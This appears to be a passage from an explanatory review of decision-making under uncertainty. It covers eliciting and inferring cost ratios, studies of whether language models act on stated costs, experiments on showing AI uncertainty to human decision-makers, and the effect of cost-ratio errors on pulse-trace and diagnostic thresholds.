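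A good question has an answer we can't already predict. Suppose the loss from a misleading pulse trace could be 2, 5, 10 or 20 times the cost of recording again. We could ask a wearer whether they would record again if the probability of a misleading trace were 0.15. A yes implies a loss of 10 or 20 times the cost, and a no implies 2 or 5 times. Asking about a probability of 0.60 is useless, because the wearer would record again under any of the four losses.

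*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to preferences with many dimensions. It keeps 200 possible sets of weights for what a user cares about. It favours the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about how the options rank, then raises the probability of the sets that fit the answer. The questions can ask for a choice between two options, a firm rule or the relative importance of two goals. A language model phrases them and interprets free-text replies.

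The test used five simulated investors, such as a cautious retiree and an aggressive young saver. Each had hidden weights, and a language model answered questions for them. After each of 15 questions, the system recommended one of 75 portfolios. *Regret* is how much worse that portfolio was for the investor than the best one available. The table gives the average regret over 50 runs per investor and includes two earlier systems, OPEN and PEBOL.

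| Questions asked | GUIDE | GUIDE with paired choices only | OPEN | PEBOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.279 | 0.678 | 0.651 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.560 | 0.461 |
| 15 | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.455 | 0.348 |

GUIDE was far better after five questions, but its regret then doubled. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that late questions of a different type worsened estimates that were already good. In normal use, the system would stop before asking them. Adding survey data on real investors made no difference on its own (0.444 with the data and 0.442 without), although Tiwari and colleagues partly credit those data for the strong start. Regret fell only in versions that could also discover new dimensions during the conversation.

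The simulated investors had fixed preferences of the same linear form that GUIDE assumes, so the test shows that GUIDE can recover such preferences when they exist. Real users may not have such preferences. Hennig and Kutlukaya's client, for example, changed the acceptable error from 10 to 20 per cent after seeing the results. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Inferring costs from decisions

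Suppose a wearer uses a trace that has a 0.08 probability of being misleading but records again when the probability is 0.12. If the loss from recording again is 1, the loss from a misleading trace must be between 1/0.12 and 1/0.08, or 8.3 and 12.5. If we had only seen the wearer use a trace at 0.01 and record again at 0.90, the loss from a misleading trace could be anything from 1.1 to 100.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove the general version. Write C₁₀ for the loss from choosing action 1 when the truth is 0, and so on. All the choices that follow from a two-by-two table depend on one number:

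c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ + C₀₁ − C₀₀ − C₁₁)

For the wearer's original loss table, this is (1 − 0)/(1 + 10 − 0 − 1) = 0.1, the familiar threshold. The fewer cases there are near the threshold, the more decisions we need to observe. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough.

Multiplying every loss by ten leaves c unchanged, so people's choices don't determine the scale of the losses. Choices can show when a person would discard an output, but not how many life years are lost through a mistake. Setting the scale requires valuing at least one loss directly, such as the 18 hours of training.

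Inferring a person's loss from their decisions also requires knowing what they believed. Someone who starts recording again when the true probability of a misleading trace reaches 0.05 may consider a misleading trace 20 times as bad as a repeat, or may consider it 10 times as bad and think the probability is 0.10. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) finds the same ambiguity in movements towards a target. People may stop short because they expect nearer targets or because they want to avoid overshooting, and it is hard to tell which from their movements alone.

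Sometimes no reasonable set of costs can explain a person's decisions if that person's beliefs are accurate. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) studied New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. For at least 20 per cent of the judges, no loss function from a broad class could explain the decisions if the judge had accurate beliefs about who would fail to appear in court. This conclusion requires assumptions about which characteristics of a defendant can affect the judge's preferences. Without such assumptions, any set of decisions would fit some loss function.

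### Stated and inferred costs in language models

Researchers can ask a language model for its belief, its decision and its costs separately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four diagnostic problems: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They assumed that it chose action a with a probability proportional to

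exp(−R(a) / β)

Here R(a) is the expected loss under the model's stated belief, and β measures how erratic the model's choices are. Doubling β and every loss leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so Yamin and colleagues set β to 1 and report only cost ratios.

They then checked how often the costs predicted the model's actual decisions. The last column covers decisions made after the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, for which they inferred the costs again.

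| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The stated costs were poor guides to the models' decisions and usually overstated how much more weight the models gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm. The comparison favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions, but that can hardly explain a gap as large as 24 against 82 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all four models, and the figures may not apply to them.

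The inferred costs weren't stable either. Without a probability in the prompt, some models almost always deferred, which implied a cost of deferring near zero. Adding the probability made them defer less often and raised the implied cost. Errors in the stated beliefs are a less likely explanation, because adding noise of about 10 per cent to those beliefs changed the typical ratios by at most 2.5 per cent.

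Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its implied ratios in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved in the wrong direction in a quarter of settings. A user who puts their own costs in a prompt therefore can't assume the model will act on them.

### Setting costs in an organisation

*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes how Amazon can decide whether to launch a supply-chain policy that improves some measures and worsens others. A manager can set the trade-off between the measures by judgement, but others with a stake in the policy may disagree. Analysts can also predict the trade-off, for example by estimating how much revenue faster delivery brings in, but they often can't check the prediction.

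Another option is to find a loss function that fits all past decisions, but there may not be one. Suppose a company once paid 50 units of investment for one unit of customer satisfaction, then refused to pay 30 for the same gain. The first decision implies that the gain is worth at least 50, and the second that it is worth at most 30. The statistical model that Yamin and colleagues used would still return a best compromise, because it treats some choices as noise. But a compromise between good and bad decisions isn't necessarily a good policy, and Ng and Imbens warn that this approach can perpetuate past mistakes.

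Managers can sometimes make a decision without knowing the exact trade-off. In one real experiment, a policy worsened both of the measures Amazon was weighing, so every reasonable trade-off favoured rejecting it. In another, the policy was worth launching if Amazon would invest at least 100 units for each unit of improvement in customer experience, so the managers only had to decide whether it would invest that much.

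### Whether people make better decisions when they see the uncertainty

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing people the uncertainty of single predictions improves their decisions. The 445 online participants classified people described in census, credit or school records, for example by judging whether a student would pass. Each judged 40 cases with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and its uncertainty.

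The prediction alone raised accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations, a figure calculated from the reported test statistics. Adding the uncertainty raised it by a further 0.27 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. In a second experiment with 600 people, four ways of displaying the uncertainty worked about equally well.

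The conditions were favourable because Marusich and colleagues used the true labels to make sure the uncertainty was well calibrated. Even so, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty in the first experiment were more accurate than the AI, so the others would have done at least as well by always following its prediction. All mistakes counted equally, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can combine a probability with unequal costs.

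In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 radiologists an AI's probabilities for diseases on chest X-rays. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports 324 patient cases. Judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

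Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both start from even odds of disease, see the same shadow, and conclude that the odds are 3 to 1. The correct probability is 0.75, but someone who counts the shadow twice gets odds of 9 to 1, or 0.90. Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless training can correct such mistakes.

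Several other recent trials measured participants' opinions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians trusted an AI's masks more when they saw its uncertainty (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5) and reviewed them about seven seconds faster. These changes are improvements only if the masks were accurate enough to justify the extra trust. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) were less confident in their decisions when the display included uncertainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty affected neither confidence nor self-reported reliance.

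*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier work that suggests one reason for the weak results. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept the recommendations the AI was sure of, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A warning is more useful when the user has another option, such as recording the pulse again.

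### Errors in the cost ratio

Since every method leaves the costs uncertain, the harm done by a wrong cost ratio matters. In a made-up example with 1,000 pulse traces, the probability of being misleading is 0.02 for 600 traces, 0.08 for 200, 0.15 for 100 and 0.40 for the other 100. The true cost of a misleading trace is 10 and the cost of recording again is 1, but the system may assume a different loss.

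| Assumed loss from a misleading trace | Threshold for recording again | Traces used | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 830 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 900 | 530 |
| 10 (correct) | 0.10 | 800 | 480 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 600 | 520 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 1,000 |

An error by a factor of two raises the total loss by only about 10 per cent, because it changes the decision only for traces between the wrong threshold and the right one, and near the right threshold both actions are almost equally good. Larger errors raise the loss by much more.

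The indicator is more sensitive to the assumed loss than the decisions are. Assuming a loss of 5 instead of 10 halves the reported risk of using every trace, including those the system still handles correctly. The order of the traces stays the same because there is only one kind of harm.

With two kinds of mistake, a modest error in the cost ratio can reverse the order of the risks. At the screening clinic's ratio of 10, the recording with a 0.05 probability of fibrillation had a risk of 0.50, and the one with a probability of 0.60 had a risk of 0.40. At a ratio of 7, which three participants in the cancer study had, the risks are 0.35 and 0.40. The best label for each recording is the same at both ratios, but a clinic that rechecks its riskiest recordings first would start with a different one.

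Disagreement between users has the same effect as an error in the ratio. The ten people in that study had thresholds from 0.03 to 0.36. For a patient with a 0.20 probability of cancer, eight of them would want the classifier to raise the alarm. At 0.10, only two would. All ten would agree about a patient at 0.02 or 0.50, so a hospital needs to settle the ratio, or ask the patient, only when the probability falls between the lowest and highest thresholds.
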